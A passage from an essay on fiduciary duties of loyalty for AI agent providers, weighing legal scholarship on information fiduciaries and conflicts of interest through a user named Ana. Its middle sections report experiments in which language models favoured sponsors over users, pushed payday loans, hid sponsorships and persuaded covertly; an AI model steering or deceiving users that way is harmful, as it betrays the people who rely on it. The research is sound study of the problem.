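Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose a stricter alternative in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022). They model their duty on fiduciary law but keep it distinct from Balkin's proposal. A company could not design digital tools or process data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust it, and users could not waive this protection. A company would owe people this duty "only to the extent of their exposure", a phrase Solove quotes. A shop that knows Ana's shoe size would owe her very little, while her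 agent's provider would owe her more each year as its memory store grew. The proposal therefore suits a long-lived agent well, although it concerns privacy law generally.

### Can a company serve both users and shareholders?

By 2019 the proposal to treat companies that hold personal knowledge as fiduciaries had supporters in both American parties and almost no academic opponents. Khan and Pozen (2019) argued against it in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. Summarizing their argument in *Balkanization on Balkinization*, Pozen called the proposal "flawed—likely beyond repair". Lina Khan later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency.

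Khan and Pozen's best-known objection is that a duty to users would conflict with company law. The directors of Facebook, their main example, owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders under Delaware law. Facebook benefits from addictive use and weak privacy norms, so being loyal to its users would mean giving up revenue. Khan and Pozen thought the directors would face an impossible choice, and that without fundamental reform they would put shareholders first.

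Tuch (2021), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that critics who see a conflict between Balkin's duties to users and directors' duties under Delaware law have confused the company with its directors. Balkin's duties would bind the company, while Delaware's bind the directors, who may pursue profit only within the law. If the law required the company to be loyal to its users, directors who deliberately ignored that requirement would also breach their duty to the company, however much money it made.

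Tuch adds that courts rarely second-guess directors about what will benefit shareholders over the long term. The standard counterexample is *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), but few directors will help a plaintiff as Henry Ford did, by testifying that his company existed to do good for everyone and "incidentally to make money".

Tuch also points to Goldman Sachs, which managed more than a trillion dollars for customers while its directors owed duties to its shareholders. When the bankrupt toy retailer eToys sued Goldman over the retailer's stock market flotation, the court did not think those duties prevented the bank from being a fiduciary. Goldman didn't argue that they did, although it would have been a convenient defence.

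Tuch is right about the law, but his reply works only if the law imposes the duty. Under the grand bargain, directors would choose whether their company joined, and could properly refuse if joining looked bad for shareholders. Pozen told Fitch that shareholders would keep winning unless a reform left directors no legal choice. A binding duty would do that, so the two sides are closer on this point than they sound.

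### Business models built on surveillance

Khan and Pozen also doubt that a company can be loyal to people whose data it needs to exploit. In a summary of their article for an online symposium, they write that Facebook has little economic reason to put users first while advertisers are its only paying customers. Balkin doesn't dispute this, and says in *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain* that the exchange of free services for data encourages companies to "surveil, addict, and manipulate" their users. But according to Khan and Pozen, he had ruled out dismantling Facebook's advertising model.

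Tuch answers that temptation is often the reason for imposing fiduciary duties. Investment banks hold large amounts of confidential client information and have many ways to profit from it. One Morgan Stanley executive said of the industry, "We are all totally conflicted—get used to it." Banks still owe fiduciary duties in much of their work. Fiduciary law also usually lets a client consent to a conflict of interest after a proper explanation.

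This reply is weakest on consent. Khan and Pozen cite surveys in which more than two-thirds of Facebook's users did not know it classified their interests and traits, and people can't give informed consent to something they don't know about. The comparison with banks is also weak because an asset manager's customers generally pay for its services, while Facebook's users don't.

Tuch concedes that a strict duty could force companies to change how they make money, but thinks the change might be desirable. He notes that even on Khan and Pozen's argument, a company would lose at most its behaviourally targeted advertising (ads chosen using what it knows about each person) and could still sell other ads. Balkin's 2020 essay likewise predicts that the fiduciary model will transform existing businesses. So the objection succeeds against a promise of loyalty that leaves targeted advertising untouched,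 but not against a duty strict enough to end it. Khan and Pozen want to change these companies' incentives, so they have some reason to welcome such a duty.

### Are platforms anything like doctors?

A doctor applies specialist knowledge to one patient's problem and needs to know embarrassing things to do it. Khan and Pozen argue that Facebook neither offers this kind of individual expertise nor needs such sensitive information. It gives people access to a communications network, and could do so without recording their interests in detail or tracking them across other websites, but it has chosen to require that data in exchange for access.

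Haupt thinks platforms resemble trustees more than professionals, while Tuch prefers to compare them with big financial firms. The trustee comparison has some merit for an agent's memory store, because a trustee can have duties over property without giving the owner expert advice. Solove complains on TeachPrivacy that Khan and Pozen took the fiduciary idea "far too literally". He wanted lawmakers to adapt concepts from fiduciary law, not courts to treat a website as a family doctor.

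A legislature doesn't need a perfect analogy to existing fiduciaries, because it can impose the duties by statute. LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation, not Common Law Duties* reached the same conclusion, observing that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary under judge-made law. Khan and Pozen therefore have a good argument against asking judges to extend the existing rules to Facebook. Their argument has less force against a new law, and it depends on the fact that social networks don't need most of what they collect.

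### Vague duties and neglected alternatives

Khan and Pozen ask what calling a company a fiduciary adds if loyalty to users doesn't come before every other interest. Balkin sometimes described the aim as stopping companies from acting like "con artists", but Pozen points out that American law already prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. He would rather governments enforced those laws properly.

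Tuch concedes that advocates of the model had not said how strict its duties would be or whether users could consent to exceptions. Solove considers this openness a strength because courts have always adapted fiduciary duties to new relationships. He has a point, but doctors and lawyers can look to a long history of decided cases, while a technology company newly subject to a duty of loyalty would have none. Richards and Hartzog's version gives courts a more concrete test, which is whether a particular design conflicts with the interests of the people whose data it uses, though "best interests" still needs a definition. The vagueness is a good reason to draft the duty carefully rather than abandon it.

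Finally, Khan and Pozen worry that fiduciary law will replace stronger measures. They would compare platforms to public infrastructure and personal data to pollution. A government that took this view might limit which businesses one company can run, tax data collection, or make companies pay for data "spills". They expect the fiduciary proposal to "cannibalize rather than complement" such reforms, partly because politicians like light-touch solutions. Pozen thought Mark Zuckerberg's interest in the fiduciary proposal should worry anyone who wanted to break up Facebook.

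Balkin denies that his model is a substitute for competition law, and warns that competition policy alone could make some threats to privacy worse. In his 2020 essay, he also proposes requiring companies to work with rival applications and let regulators inspect their algorithms. Khan and Pozen's prediction is hard to test, because the fiduciary proposal never took hold in law and so has had little chance to displace anything. Their fear is most convincing about the grand bargain, which would remove state privacy protections by design. A duty that added to existing law would leave those protections in place.

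### Cohen's objection about scale

In *Scaling Trust and Other Fictions*, Cohen raises a problem that a stricter duty wouldn't solve. She observes that doctors, lawyers and priests "operated on small scales and at human rhythms for a reason". Their duties presuppose two people who can understand each other's needs, whereas a platform's automated systems make decisions about huge numbers of people almost instantly. Cohen thinks Balkin's proposal ignores this difference. She is nearly as critical of Khan's preference for antitrust law, which was designed to deal with very large companies and can do little about the harms of personalisation.

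Tuch's examples partly answer the question. BlackRock, an asset manager, managed $8.68 trillion at the end of 2020, so fiduciary duties can evidently exist at enormous scale. But most of its customers want their money to grow, and anyone can check whether it did. Users of an agent may want opposite things. After recovering from an illness, one person will be grateful for a reminder about a check-up, while another will have spent months trying not to think about the illness.

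An agent brings back some individual attention, since it can adjust to what Ana has told it. But the provider makes decisions for all users at once, such as when its engineers change which memories the system retrieves. Probably none of those engineers has read Ana's file, and she would be alarmed if they had.

Cohen's objection is therefore strongest against duties that require understanding what is good for a particular person. A provider can't promise to know what is best for Ana, as an old family doctor might. But it doesn't need to understand her to keep a promise not to sell her secrets, and it can keep that promise as well for a hundred million people as for one.

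### What changes with a personal agent

Marks thinks Balkin and Zittrain's idea of treating companies as fiduciaries fits those that sell AI systems better than the digital platforms they applied it to. He argues that fiduciary law has always required a defined purpose, a meaningful delegation by the person it protects, and a vulnerability that comes from trust, and that digital platforms lacked all three. Someone who opened a Facebook account, for example, did not put Facebook in charge of anything in particular. Companies now sell AI systems as advisers, therapists, agents and companions, which encourages a kind of reliance that platforms never had.

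To decide whether a system makes its deployer a fiduciary, Marks would look at how the company markets and designs it, how it presents itself in conversation, and how people rely on it. This is wider than Lange's account, which rests on the provider's undertaking, and it adds that a model can create the duty by what it writes. Suppose the provider advertises a general assistant, but over the years the agent starts telling Ana she can depend on it for advice about her medication. Marks would count those messages as evidence of a fiduciary relationship, and the deployer would be responsible for them.

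Marks places AI systems on a spectrum of self-presentation. At one end are systems, such as therapy apps, that companies deliberately market for roles fiduciaries traditionally fill. At the other, users attribute to a system an authority it was never presented as having, as when a lonely person treats a recipe bot as a confessor. A system's position on the spectrum affects whether duties exist and who bears them. Even for systems like therapy apps, the deployer's duties would cover only what the system actually undertook to do.

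Ana's agent is well towards the fiduciary end of the spectrum for the tasks she has delegated, and it is easy to show that trusting it makes her vulnerable. Showing that it has a defined purpose is harder. A therapy app has an obvious one, but Ana's agent might answer her landlord in the morning and edit chapter twelve at night.

Each of those tasks has its own purpose, so Marks's account can work task by task. But the tasks share one memory store, so the fact about Ana's antidepressants is still there when the agent writes to the landlord. Balkin's theory helps because its duties follow the information, not the task. A court could use Marks's account to decide whether the provider is a fiduciary, and Balkin's to decide what happens to the information afterwards. Together, they would cover Ana's situation better than either does alone.

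Marks believes that courts can start treating these companies as fiduciaries now, using the fact-specific inquiry they have long used to identify new fiduciary relationships. *AI Agents are not ready* gives a more sceptical analysis under the US law of agency. It finds the relationship poorly defined because trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an agent does. That makes a particular failure hard to trace, but the company offering the service may still owe the user duties.

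### Who pays for the agent

Khan and Pozen's objections seem weaker if Ana pays a monthly subscription for her agent. She is then the customer, and the provider loses money if she leaves. Her agent needs to read her mail to answer it, so much of the data collection is necessary for the service. The agent also exercises judgement about her particular affairs, which Facebook didn't do. Consent is better too, because Ana connected her mailbox herself, but it is far from complete, because she didn't know the agent would use her calendar to work out that she had separated.

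A subscription doesn't remove every conflict of interest. If Ana pays a flat fee, the provider saves money whenever it handles her request with a cheaper, less capable model. Six years of memory may also make her reluctant to leave, even if she can export a summary. The provider can still take a commission from the letting agency whose flats it recommends. Fiduciary law has long dealt with similar conflicts, such as those of lawyers who charge fixed fees and financial advisers who earn commissions. Marks's duty of loyalty would prohibit the letting agency's commission if it worked as a kickback.

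Khan and Pozen's objection is stronger if advertisers pay for the agent. Facebook can place an advertisement for a flat beside a friend's holiday photos, and Ana can scroll past it. An agent that she has asked to find a flat can leave better ones off the list, and she may never learn that they existed. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe agents that compare prices with what they have learned about a user's willingness to pay, then buy with stored payment details. A landlord would pay well to reach someone who has just separated and whose highest affordable rent is on file.

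Some advertising would be compatible with loyalty. If the provider labelled an advertisement clearly, chose it without using Ana's memory store, and kept it from affecting the agent's recommendations, it would be no worse than one in a newspaper. Choosing an advertisement because she takes antidepressants would use what she had confided for someone else's profit, and on Richards and Hartzog's view, her clicking "accept" would not excuse it. Selling a place on her shortlist would be worse still, because she had asked the agent to choose for her. An advertising-funded provider could therefore be a fiduciary only if it gave up the kinds of advertising for which an agent's memory is most valuable.

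Tuch notes that Balkin applies his fiduciary model whether or not the user pays. Some companies will say that this is too much to ask of a free service, but it seems right, since a doctor at a free clinic owes patients the same confidentiality as one in private practice. Exempting free services would be hardest on people like Ana, who is in debt and may have to cancel her subscription. If she moved to the free plan, the provider would still have six years of information about her and could do her just as much harm with it.

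## Whose side must the agent take, and how far?

A provider with six years of information about Ana has many ways to profit from it. Fiduciary law addresses that temptation with two strict rules. Under the no-conflict rule, a fiduciary may not act for someone in a matter where the fiduciary's own interest, or a duty to somebody else, conflicts with that person's interests. Under the no-profit rule, a fiduciary may not keep a gain that came from the position. The client can waive either rule, but only after hearing the relevant facts.

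*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives an example of a forbidden profit. A buyer sends an agent to purchase 100 widgets for $10,000, and the agent finds them for $9,000. The agent may not bill the buyer $10,000 and keep the $1,000 difference. The saving belongs to the buyer, even though the buyer was willing to spend the full amount.

### Why a good result is no defence

The rules apply even when the client benefits. In *Boardman v Phipps*, a family trust owned shares in a badly run textile company. While representing the trust, its solicitor and one of its beneficiaries learned information that they used to buy control of the company with their own money. They turned the business round, and the trust's shares gained value along with theirs. In 1966 the House of Lords accepted that both men had acted honestly, but still made them hand over their profit, less an allowance for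 their work.

Lange uses the simpler case of a trustee who puts trust money into a venture that she also profits from. She is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because the wrong lies in the basis of her decision. This strictness is justified because the beneficiaries can't know what she would have chosen without the personal stake, a court can't easily reconstruct it, and she may not be sure herself. Even if the venture succeeds, she might otherwise have chosen a better one.

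The same reasoning covers information. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that a lawyer who uses a client's disclosures to trade shares is disloyal even if the client loses nothing. They would apply this to a company that runs a shopping agent and collects commercial intelligence from its users' purchases. Ana might never lose any money, but she shared the information to get her shopping done.

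Lange goes further and says that a conflict of interest is itself a breach. That can't be quite right, since he also allows providers to profit, and any way of charging Ana, even a flat subscription, gives the provider some interest that differs from hers. A more workable version is that the provider breaches its duty when it lets its own interest influence what the agent does for Ana, or builds the agent so that this is likely. She would not have to prove that she lost money.

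### What the provider rewards

A human adviser's conflict of interest is usually easy to find, for example in a commission agreement, but a provider's may lie in whatever measure its engineers are trying to raise during training. Lange distinguishes three kinds of measure.

Rewarding an agent for real benefit to the user creates no conflict, because loyalty already requires the agent to provide it. For Ana's flat, the measure might be whether she can still afford the rent a year later. Satisfaction ratings are a poorer guide, because people can be pleased with bad advice. Lange treats reliance on them as mainly a problem of competence, under the duty of care. That reliance becomes disloyal if the provider knows the ratings are misleading but does not correct them because doing so would reduce use of the product. Engagement measures tied to retention or revenue create the real conflict. If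 the provider rewards its agent for the number of days Ana opens the app, an agent that sorts out her debt in a fortnight will score worse than one that discusses it with her for a year.

Lange takes a three-level remedy for conflicts of interest from fiduciary law. The provider must eliminate a conflict if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict, so that its own interest doesn't shape its judgement. If neither is possible, it must stop the activity that creates the conflict. To neutralise a conflict, he would have the provider separate the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the agent's behaviour, bring in independent reviewers, record why it made each decision, and make identifiable people accountable for each one.

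Lange doubts that this will be enough. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, so a firm can change one without the other. In a commercial assistant, the engagement measure is often closely tied to what the training rewards, and engineers struggle to separate them. He concludes that the third level applies where they can't. The activity that has to stop could be as narrow as training on retention data, which a provider can give up without switching the assistants off or going out of business.

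### A dishwasher and a commission

Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* gives the example of Bob, who asks his agent for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. A loyal agent compares the machines by Bob's criteria, while a disloyal one may favour manufacturers that pay its provider. Bob still gets a dishwasher from the disloyal agent, but probably not the best one for him.

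Some numbers show how little disloyalty this takes. Suppose that Ana needs a dishwasher, and that after paying for it she would be $100 better off with machine A and $92 better off with machine B. The maker of B pays the provider a commission of $15. The agent ranks the machines like this:

score = value to Ana + *w* × commission

The weight *w* is how much a dollar for the provider counts compared with a dollar for Ana. Machine A scores 100 and machine B scores 92 + 15*w*, so the agent picks B when *w* is above 8/15, or about 0.53. An agent can give Ana's interests almost twice the weight of the provider's and still choose the wrong machine.

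Ana loses $8, which she is unlikely to notice. But if the agent makes 40 such purchases a year for six years, she loses 40 × 6 × $8 = $1,920, and the provider collects $3,600.

The agent switches once *w* exceeds the gap in value divided by the commission. If B were worth $99 to Ana, the agent would switch once *w* passed 1/15, or about 0.07. A small bias therefore changes only close decisions, which are the hardest to criticise afterwards.

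Under the no-profit rule, the provider would have to pass the commission on to Ana. B would then be worth 92 + 15 = $107 to her, and a loyal agent should choose it instead, so the commission does harm only because the provider keeps it. Another remedy is for the provider to accept the same commission on every dishwasher, which removes its financial reason to prefer B. But the provider would still earn nothing if Ana had her old machine repaired, so the agent would still have a conflict of interest when advising her whether to buy at all.

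### How models behave when a sponsor pays

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same arithmetic to study real models. They assume a model's choice depends on a weighted sum of the user's benefit and the company's, so the *w* in Ana's example is the company's weight divided by the user's. They also allow for a general lean towards sponsored products that doesn't depend on how much the user or the company benefits.

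In the main experiment, a model worked as a travel assistant for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. Its instructions encouraged it to favour those airlines but didn't require it to. A user asked for a flight, and the model could recommend a sponsored one or a similar one at little more than half the price. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

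When Wu and colleagues varied the commission and the user's wealth, most models responded to what the ticket would mean for the user, but less consistently to the size of the commission. They still favored the sponsor moderately to strongly. This suggests that telling a language model a sponsor exists may be enough to make it favor the sponsor, even if nobody programs in a weight like *w*.

None of the models lied about the flights. In a second test, the user had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Many models brought up the sponsored alternative anyway, and on average they failed to disclose the sponsorship in about 65% of those cases. Claude 4.5 Opus was fairly loyal in what it recommended, and never or almost never made the sponsored flight sound better than the one the user wanted, but it hid the sponsorship almost every time.

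The most important result for Ana is about debt. Wu and colleagues had users describe serious money troubles to models whose instructions encouraged them to promote payday lenders, which make short, very expensive loans. Every model in the reported comparison except Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lenders in at least 60% of trials. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on twelve models in *Just Ask for a Table*. The two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Their method counted any mention of a payday lender as promotion, so it could count a warning, but they read 30 replies and estimated the resulting error at below 2%.

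The travel blog View from the Wing objects that these models were only following instructions, and that a customer may have good reasons not to want the cheapest ticket. The test is no evidence that ChatGPT or Gemini was steering its ordinary users. But the flights differed mainly in price, and a model that follows instructions doesn't protect Ana if the instructions come from the provider. Even when Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to act only in the customer's interest, it still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. The commercial models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact percentages may no longer hold, but the experiments show that a provider could make an agent disloyal with a sentence or two that the user never sees.

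Maier and colleagues found that when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the open models' rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0%, and the OpenAI models' rate fell from 53% to zero. But each model in this test had only two flights to compare, so a table was bound to reveal the cheaper one. Ana's agent may search hundreds of dishwashers and choose which five to put in the table, so it could leave out the cheaper ones.

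### Would Ana notice?

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. They had secretly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that moved sponsored books up the results, 22.4% of participants chose one. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, which was not a significant increase. When the chatbot tried to persuade people to choose a sponsored book, 61.2% did.

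Only 22.3% of people who talked to the persuasive chatbot reported any bias. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its intentions, it was less persuasive (40.7%), and fewer participants reported bias (14.6%). Most people who had preferred keeping their book to taking a dollar still did after learning about the sponsorship. They may have been happy with the book, but as in the trustee's case, that doesn't make the advice loyal.

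Those chatbots were talking to their users for the first time. Wu and colleagues leave the effect of memory to future work, so nobody can yet say how much six years of it would add. Memory would probably make steering harder to notice. Ana's agent knows which features she checks and ignores, so it could choose products whose defects she won't look for. It could also steer her with true reasons. If she once complained that the old dishwasher woke her up, the agent could recommend B because it is quiet and leave out that it uses more water.

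Personalisation also stops people from catching a biased adviser in the usual way, by comparing notes. A journalist can discover that an agent recommends B to everyone. But if it recommends B to Ana because of the noise and something else to her neighbour because of the price, each recommendation looks like a response to the person. Ana's friends can't tell her that she got the wrong answer, because nobody else asked quite the same question.

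The agent also knows from its memory what Ana can afford. In Wu and colleagues' main experiment, models recommended the expensive flight 64.1% of the time to users who seemed well off and 48.6% of the time to those who seemed poor. Those models had to guess from hints such as a person's job, but Ana's agent has her card statements.

### Advertising and shopping agents today

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and had launched them in five more countries by August, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). They appear on the free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan. *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the company labels each advertisement, keeps it apart from the answer, and runs the advertising system separately from the chat model. Advertisers can't alter answers or see anyone's conversations, and OpenAI says it does not optimise for time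 spent in ChatGPT.

This is a serious attempt to neutralise the conflict. An alternative is to put the advertisement inside the answer. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests how people respond to such placements, observes that an advertisement there may read more smoothly without a label and feel intrusive with one, so a provider that chose this format would have a reason to drop the label. Salvi and colleagues' results also support keeping advertisements separate from the answer, since sponsored books gained little from their position and much from the chatbot's persuasion.

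How ChatGPT chooses advertisements is harder to defend. It may use saved memories and recent chats to choose them if the user has memory and personalised advertising turned on. OpenAI does not share this information with advertisers, but it still earns money from what users confided, which the no-profit rule forbids without informed consent. Users can turn off personalisation, clear the data, pay for a plan without advertisements, or accept fewer messages on a free plan without them. These options make consent more meaningful, but users give informed consent only if they know what their memories contain.

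OpenAI also keeps advertisements away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. That rule does not limit which memories may influence the choice of advertisement, so it would not by itself stop the memory that Ana takes antidepressants from affecting which advertisements she sees beside a recipe.

A shopping agent has a more direct conflict of interest, because it makes the recommendation itself. Genasci Smith and colleagues' main example is "Buy for Me", which Amazon introduced in April 2025 to buy products from other companies' websites while the shopper stays in the Amazon app. Amazon has since moved these abilities into Alexa for Shopping. The service gives customers more choice, but Amazon has an incentive to keep customers in its app, record what they buy from competitors, and steer customers towards its advertising partners. Customers don't learn how the agent weighs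 Amazon's products against others, or whether its recommendations favour their interests or Amazon's margins.

In *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (2026), Owens and Law report that Walmart's chief executive told investors that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who didn't. People with more to buy may be more likely to use Sparky, so the figure doesn't prove that it persuades anyone. A shop's own assistant can reasonably work for the shop, provided customers know it. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* similarly accepts either an agent that works for its user or one that the user understands works for a company. The problem arises when a company sells a shop assistant as a personal agent.

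### Why disclosure is not enough

Genasci Smith and colleagues think companies should tell users about every commission, but that this won't solve the problem. Disclosure works for people who have the time and skill to assess it, and somewhere else to go if they dislike what they learn. An agent's user may never see the options the agent rejected, and may have let it act without asking, even to accept a website's terms. If Ana's agent orders the dishwasher while she is asleep, she won't see a label on the product page.

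Salvi and colleagues' experiment supports them. In one version, they warned participants that the chatbot would promote some books and marked each of those books "Sponsored". Of these participants, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, which was not significantly lower than the 61.2% without a warning. People can learn from a label that a recommendation is biased, but not what an unbiased adviser would have recommended.

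Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore propose a duty of loyalty with four parts. Companies would disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent. They would not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests. Companies would use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. The agent would need the user's agreement before taking some high-stakes actions, such as financial ones.

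The proposal is narrow. It applies only when an agent acts with a user's delegated authority, and would begin with regulated fields such as health care and finance. Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to create the duty because they doubt that courts will find one in existing agency law, under which the principal must have direct control over the agent. (A draft bill, the AI AGENT Act, contains a version of it.)

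Starting with health and finance is politically sensible, but it fits a long-lived agent badly. Ana's dishwasher purchase falls in neither field, yet her agent could still use her card statements to decide how much she will pay, and the losses on 240 small purchases add up. The restriction on data protects her best because it still applies to what the agent has learned when it moves on to other tasks.

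### Loyal to Ana, within the law

An agent that takes Ana's side against its provider will also take her side against her landlord, her husband and anyone else she deals with. Riedl and Desai propose that developers train AI agents to be loyal to the user except where the action would break the law. They think the usual training aims of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness leave out loyalty. In one of their examples, an agent with a $500 limit finds the same item at $425 and at $450, and pays $450 because its company has a deal with that seller. The agent was helpful and did no obvious harm, since the user got the item within budget, but a human agent who did this would have been disloyal.

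Riedl and Desai then change the example so that money is not the motive. The agent picks the more expensive of two identical phonographs because the seller is committed to ending animal cruelty, a cause the agent's training favours. They count this as disloyal too. Lange's account supports them. He thinks a trustee breaches good faith if her own ideology drives her investments, even when the investments do well. Ana may care about animals and be glad to pay $25 more, but the agent should tell her about the seller and let her decide.

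Riedl and Desai's loyal agent also has duties to the people it deals with. In the law of agency, a seller who doesn't know an agent is acting for somebody else can hold the agent to the contract. Software can't pay, so the seller needs to know who is behind it. Riedl and Desai want developers to treat disclosure as part of honesty, so that an agent identifies itself as an AI and says whom it represents. Otherwise someone could use bots to reserve every table in a restaurant, resell the bookings, and leave the restaurant with the loss when nobody turns up.

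### The lawyer as friend, and the case against

Lawyers have argued for decades about whether the law is a strict enough limit, because they often have to help clients do things that are legal but unkind. Charles Fried, a Harvard law professor, defended them in *The Lawyer as Friend* (1976). He observed that people may give their friends and family more care than they give strangers, even if strangers need it more. A lawyer, he argued, is a friend for a limited purpose, who adopts the client's interests in dealing with the legal system. The lawyer may therefore use a technical rule to defeat a fair claim. But Fried held that a lawyer may not lie, or personally abuse and humiliate an opponent, because those are the lawyer's own acts and not merely results of the rules.

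David Luban, a philosopher of legal ethics, attacked this kind of role morality in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988). He argues that "I was only doing my job" excuses an act only to the extent that the institution behind the job is justified. In a criminal trial, a partisan defence has a strong justification because it protects one person against the power of the state. In most civil disputes, Luban thinks, the best argument for having partisan lawyers on each side is that the alternatives aren't clearly better. That is too weak to excuse serious harm to other people, so the lawyer is as responsible for it as anyone else would be.

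Luban's criticism applies even more strongly to a personal agent. A court has a judge, rules of evidence and often a lawyer on the other side, and these correct some of the damage that partisans do. When Ana's agent writes to her landlord, the only person on the other side may be the landlord himself, reading his email after work. One tenant who sends a landlord ten demands in a night is a nuisance, but if a provider trains its agent to do this, landlords across the city will get them.

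But Fried is right about why people need someone on their side. Ana would be at a disadvantage against a large letting company, which may have its own lawyers and software that sets the rent. If her agent had to be neutral, only the company would have someone on its side. The best position draws on both views. The agent should pursue Ana's goals and not the landlord's, but acting for her doesn't justify methods that would be wrong for her to use herself.

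In Lange's summary, Gabriel and Keeling's *A Matter of Principle?* (2025) treats alignment as an arrangement between four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. A system can go wrong by harming the user to serve the developer, as in the dishwasher case, or by harming others to serve the user. Gabriel and Keeling look for principles that treat all the parties' claims fairly.

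Ana's agent should not give her landlord's interests any weight when it bargains for her. That weight would be *w* again, with the landlord in the provider's place, and Ana's negotiator would be quietly working for both sides. Other people's claims should instead limit what the agent will do for anyone, and Ana should be able to find out those limits in advance. If she asks for something beyond them, the agent should refuse openly, and she can then do it herself or ask somebody else. It must not pretend to bargain hard while settling for a rent that it considers fair to the landlord.

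### Ana's landlord and Ana's husband

Suppose a landlord asks $1,400 a month for a flat, and Ana could pay $1,500. Her agent can offer $1,300, point to cheaper flats nearby and keep her limit to itself. It can't falsely claim that she has another offer. Fried would forbid a lawyer to tell that lie, and it may also fail Riedl and Desai's test, since a lie that induces someone to sign a contract can be fraud. If the landlord's draft lease puts the rent at $140, the agent should point out the missing zero. English courts have long refused to let a buyer hold a seller to an offer that the buyer knew was a mistake.

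Keeping Ana's limit secret may be harder than it sounds. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an AI agent shop for a consumer whose tastes and circumstances it knew from a written description. From the conversation alone, the seller's side could infer what the consumer would pay almost dollar for dollar. They found that the agent revealed this by talking like someone buying for that kind of person, which is a different problem from ignoring an instruction to keep a budget confidential. They conclude that better instructions won't fix it and that designers will have to give up some personalisation. To get Ana a good rent, the part of the system that writes to the landlord might have to know very little about her beyond what she wants in a flat.

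The landlord might use an agent from the same provider. Owens and Law point out that an estate agent can't represent both the seller, who wants a high price, and the buyer, who wants a low one. A provider with hundreds of millions of users can't turn away everyone who does business with another customer, but it can keep the two memory stores completely separate and let each agent bargain for its own user. It should also refuse any fee that depends on the lease being signed, because that would give it a reason to make both agents settle quickly.

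Dealing with Ana's estranged husband is harder because the agent knows so much about him. Six years of her messages describe his temper, his money worries and his quarrel with his brother. Suppose Ana asks the agent to leave a savings account out of the financial statement she must give the divorce court. Hiding it would be unlawful, so under Riedl and Desai's rule the agent must refuse.

Ana then asks the agent to delay the sale of the house until her husband runs short of money and accepts a smaller share. Many legal systems would allow some delay. Fried would let a lawyer use it, while Luban would hold the lawyer responsible for its effect on the husband. The agent can truthfully write that Ana isn't ready to sell, because that is her decision. It should not invent problems with the paperwork, and it has no duty to suggest the tactic unprompted. Loyalty requires the agent to pursue what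 Ana has decided, but she may be angrier at midnight than she will be when she and her husband next have to discuss the house.

Fried's ban on personal abuse is especially important here. An agent that has read every quarrel could write the sentence most likely to hurt her husband, and nothing in the law of contract or divorce would necessarily prevent it. A decent friend with the same knowledge would refuse. (If Ana threatened to injure him, the agent would face the separate question of whether to warn somebody.)

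### An agent from work

The cases so far have involved only one user and a provider. If Ana's employer supplies the agent, the employer is a third party that chooses the agent, pays for it and gives it instructions. Lange leaves such cases open, because his argument is about people who use an assistant voluntarily, and an employee may have no real choice.

The order in which an agent follows instructions favours the employer. Riedl and Desai describe the "chain of command" in OpenAI's published rules for its models as of February 2025, under which a model should follow the platform's instructions first, then those of the developer that builds on it, and then the user's. An employer that sets up an agent for its staff would normally write instructions at the developer's level, so they would outrank anything Ana typed.

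This is fine for ordinary work. If the agent negotiates with a supplier, it should get a good price for the company, even if Ana knows the supplier and would like to be generous. The company is the principal, and Ana is using the agent on its behalf, much as she would use a company secretary.

The difficulty begins when the agent invites Ana to confide in it. If it offers to help her plan sick leave, for example, she might mention the antidepressants. American company lawyers face a similar problem when they interview staff during an investigation, so they give an Upjohn warning, named after a 1981 Supreme Court case, that they represent the company and not the employee. A workplace agent should do the same. A line in the staff handbook would not be enough because, as Lange notes, people forget warnings given when they sign up or assume that the warning doesn't apply to the current conversation.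 The agent should repeat it when Ana starts to discuss her health or her future at the company.

An employer might instead pay for a personal agent as a benefit, like health insurance. Paying does not have to make the employer the principal. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may accept a fee from someone other than the client if the client gives informed consent, the payer doesn't interfere with the lawyer's judgement, and the client's information stays protected. The same conditions would work for an agent. Ana's employer could pay, but could not write the agent's instructions or read its memory store, and would have to let her keep the agent when she left.

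An employer that controls a work agent should not also get employees' confidences through it. If the employer advertises the agent as Ana's own assistant and then asks it which employees are likely to resign, the employer is using her trust against her. Her consent would be a poor excuse, because her manager might see refusing the agent as disloyal. Until Ana knows whom the work agent represents, she should not give it access to her personal agent's memory store, and she should answer the recruiters from home.

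## What may the agent repeat, and to whom?

Ana can keep her secrets from an agent at work, but her personal agent can't do much for her without passing some of them on. It has to name her drug to renew a prescription and state her income to rent a flat. Each time, it also decides which of several thousand other stored facts to leave out. Lawyers and doctors have long had rules about what they may disclose, and English judges have developed a law of confidence that can bind anybody.

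### Three rules of confidence

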